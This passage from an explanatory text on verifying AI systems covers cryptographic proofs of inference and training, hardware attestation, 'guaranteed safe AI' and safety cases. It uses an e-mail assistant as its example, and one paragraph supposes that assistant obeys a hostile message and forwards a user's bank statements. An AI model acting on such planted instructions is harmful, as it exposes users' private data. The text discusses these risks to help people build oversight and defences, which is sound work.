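Proofs of this kind are becoming much faster to produce. *ZKTorch* (2025) cut the time to prove a run of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from 8,663 seconds to 1,398 by combining many small proofs incrementally. The table also lists other systems that Xia and colleagues and Solberg describe. The tests used different hardware and settings, so the times show only rough magnitudes.

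| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 13 minutes |
| *ZKTorch* | One run of the model | 6 billion | 23 minutes |
| Sable | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | The next token after 1,024 others | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 |

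Proving inference is now practical for some uses. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation it covers, and Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That is too expensive for every e-mail, but a customer could demand proofs for a random sample of answers. The provider would have to commit to each answer before learning whether the customer wanted a proof of it.

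Proofs of training are much further behind. With VeriLoRA, proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as running it, and the proof covers only a small set of added parameters, while the large base model stays fixed. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take between one and a half and three days. VeriDP, a newer system for private training, has handled models of up to 11.2 million parameters, taking up to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core.

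One way to avoid this computation is to prove something about the finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests whether a committed model performs as well as claimed on inputs that the auditor chooses, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the parts of the calculation that the system covers took 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge. Committing to the parameters took about two minutes per billion, or roughly half an hour in total. But a good score doesn't show which data the developer used, so this kind of proof wouldn't reassure the hospital's patients.

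Proofs of inference also cover a slightly different model from the original. To avoid the rounding problems described earlier, Sable replaces ordinary arithmetic with exact calculations on whole numbers. In one test, the converted model's top choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. The proof covers only the converted model, so it is useful to customers only if the provider serves them that version.

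Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the model's parameters, and roughly 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. Sable suits open models, or auditors whom the provider trusts with this information. FlashProve, built by Anthropic, keeps the parameters secret. Solberg, who works for a company with a competing system, reports that FlashProve's designers used a proof-checking program to prove the protocol correct, but only tested the code that implements it. Anyone who relies on FlashProve's proofs is therefore relying partly on tests.

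A proof of inference doesn't show that an answer is safe. If the e-mail assistant reads a hostile message and forwards the user's bank statements, the provider can still produce a valid proof that the advertised model generated the instruction to forward them. In principle, a provider could use the same technique to prove that CaMeL's interpreter had checked the policy before sending a message. That proof would be more useful to the user, and the interpreter's check takes far less computation than running the model.

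### Cheaper evidence that requires more trust

Special hardware can provide similar evidence much faster. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A customer can then check the signature to learn which program ran. This process is called attestation.

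The customer then has to trust the manufacturer and the design of the protected area, as Xia and colleagues point out. Spectre, the attack that got around seL4's proof, is a reason for caution. Attestation still helps an owner who would otherwise take the provider's word a great deal, because the provider can now cheat only with a flaw in the chip or help from its maker.

Other methods require different kinds of trust. Several providers can run the same calculation and settle any disagreement by checking the disputed step, which works if at least one of them is honest. A customer can also check the internal calculations for statistical fingerprints of the advertised model, though a dishonest provider might learn to imitate them.

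*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run but reveals only those along a path through the network. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the customer can check the proof in about 12 milliseconds. For the same model, zkLLM needs 388 seconds to produce a proof and more than two seconds to check it. Checking one path could miss a change elsewhere in the network, so the strength of the evidence depends on how a cheating provider would alter the calculation and how many paths the customer checks.

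### Guaranteed safe AI

So far, the guarantees have covered pictures, records and tool calls. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious approach called "guaranteed safe AI", which aims to cover what an AI system does to the world. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the notation used earlier, the proof would establish that

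Pr[the system violates *S*] ≤ *p*,

where *S* is now the specification and the probability is calculated within the world model.

One objection is that nobody can prove the world model is accurate, which is also true of the model behind any other proof. For the e-mail assistant, the world model would have to predict what Dana does after reading a summary that falsely reports a payment as approved. It would also have to cover attackers who study it to find what it leaves out.

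Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It could allow for everything Dana might plausibly do, and the proof would have to hold in every case. The system could also compare the model's predictions with what happens and stop when they disagree. These are good precautions, but if the model allows for too much, it will be impossible to prove any useful system safe. Stopping also comes too late if the first wrong prediction has already led to a large payment to a thief.

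Another objection is that nobody can define harm formally. Rando and colleagues found this difficult even for chatbots, which only write text. The natural reply is to specify something narrower, such as "no payment above fifty dollars without the user's approval". CaMeL succeeds partly because its guarantee is narrow in this way. It covers the tool calls but not their consequences, so it needs no model of Dana. Guaranteed safe AI looks most promising for systems with a narrow task and well-understood surroundings, and least promising for a general assistant, because a narrow specification would leave out most of the harm the assistant could do.

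### Safety cases

Developers who can't prove that a system is safe can still make a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people, and researchers are now debating how to apply them to the most advanced AI systems.

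A safety case for the e-mail assistant might begin with the claim that it is acceptably safe for handling one company's office mail. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the assistant can't send mail to unapproved addresses, that employees will notice most false summaries, and that the company can undo a mistaken payment. A proof about the interpreter and an attestation of the running program could support the first claim. The developer would need to run an experiment with employees for the second and check the company's bank contract for the third.

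This format can include evidence that no theorem covers, and it shows readers which claims have little support. It also makes clear that somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because a proof that a failure has a probability of at most *p* doesn't show whether *p* is low enough.

Developers may select the evidence that favours them, because they write the argument, choose the tests and want to release the product. Pavlovic and Seidel describe a similar conflict of interest in the security business, where the people who sell protection also estimate how much attackers would steal. They argue that people choose scientific hypotheses because they are easy to test and disprove, and deceptions because they are hard to disprove. A developer may make claims that are hard to disprove without meaning to deceive anyone, since vague claims are easier to support.

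The five conditions help a reviewer resist this. For each claim in the safety case, the developer should state in advance what result would make them withdraw it, and report every test they ran, including those that went badly. The reviewer should also be able to order tests that the developer didn't choose, and have them run by people who gain nothing from the release. Cryptographic proofs and attestation can then help confirm that the system under review is the one customers will use.
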